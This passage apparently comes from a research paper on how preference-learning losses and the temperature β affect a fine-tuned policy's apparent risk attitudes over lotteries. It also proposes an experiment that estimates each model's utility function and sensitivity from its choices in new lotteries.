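of picking the first lottery. The policy has the same utility function as the raters, and only its sensitivity has changed, from s to s/β. The squared and hinge losses distort the strength of the preferences, but the policy still favours whichever lottery most raters favour. No loss with this property can turn risk-neutral raters into a policy that favours the safe option in the lotteries they judged.

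A simple measure of risk-taking, such as the share of safe choices, could nevertheless show a large effect, because a small β turns a narrow preference into an almost certain choice. If raters choose a sure payment 60% of the time, a policy trained with a small β would look far more risk-averse than the raters by this measure, when it had only become more consistent. On lotteries where raters choose the gamble 60% of the time, the same policy would look far more risk-seeking.

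A useful experiment would therefore train models on one set of lottery choices, varying the loss and β, then estimate each model's utility function and sensitivity from its choices in new lotteries. New lotteries are needed because the calculation above covers only pairs that the policy has fitted. If the shape of the loss affects how a model extends the raters' choices to unfamiliar gambles, the effect would appear there. Wang and colleagues have already fitted utility functions in this way to models without such training. The best function predicted 94% of the choices of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 70% of its base model's, so researchers would also have to check that each model's choices were consistent enough to reveal an attitude.
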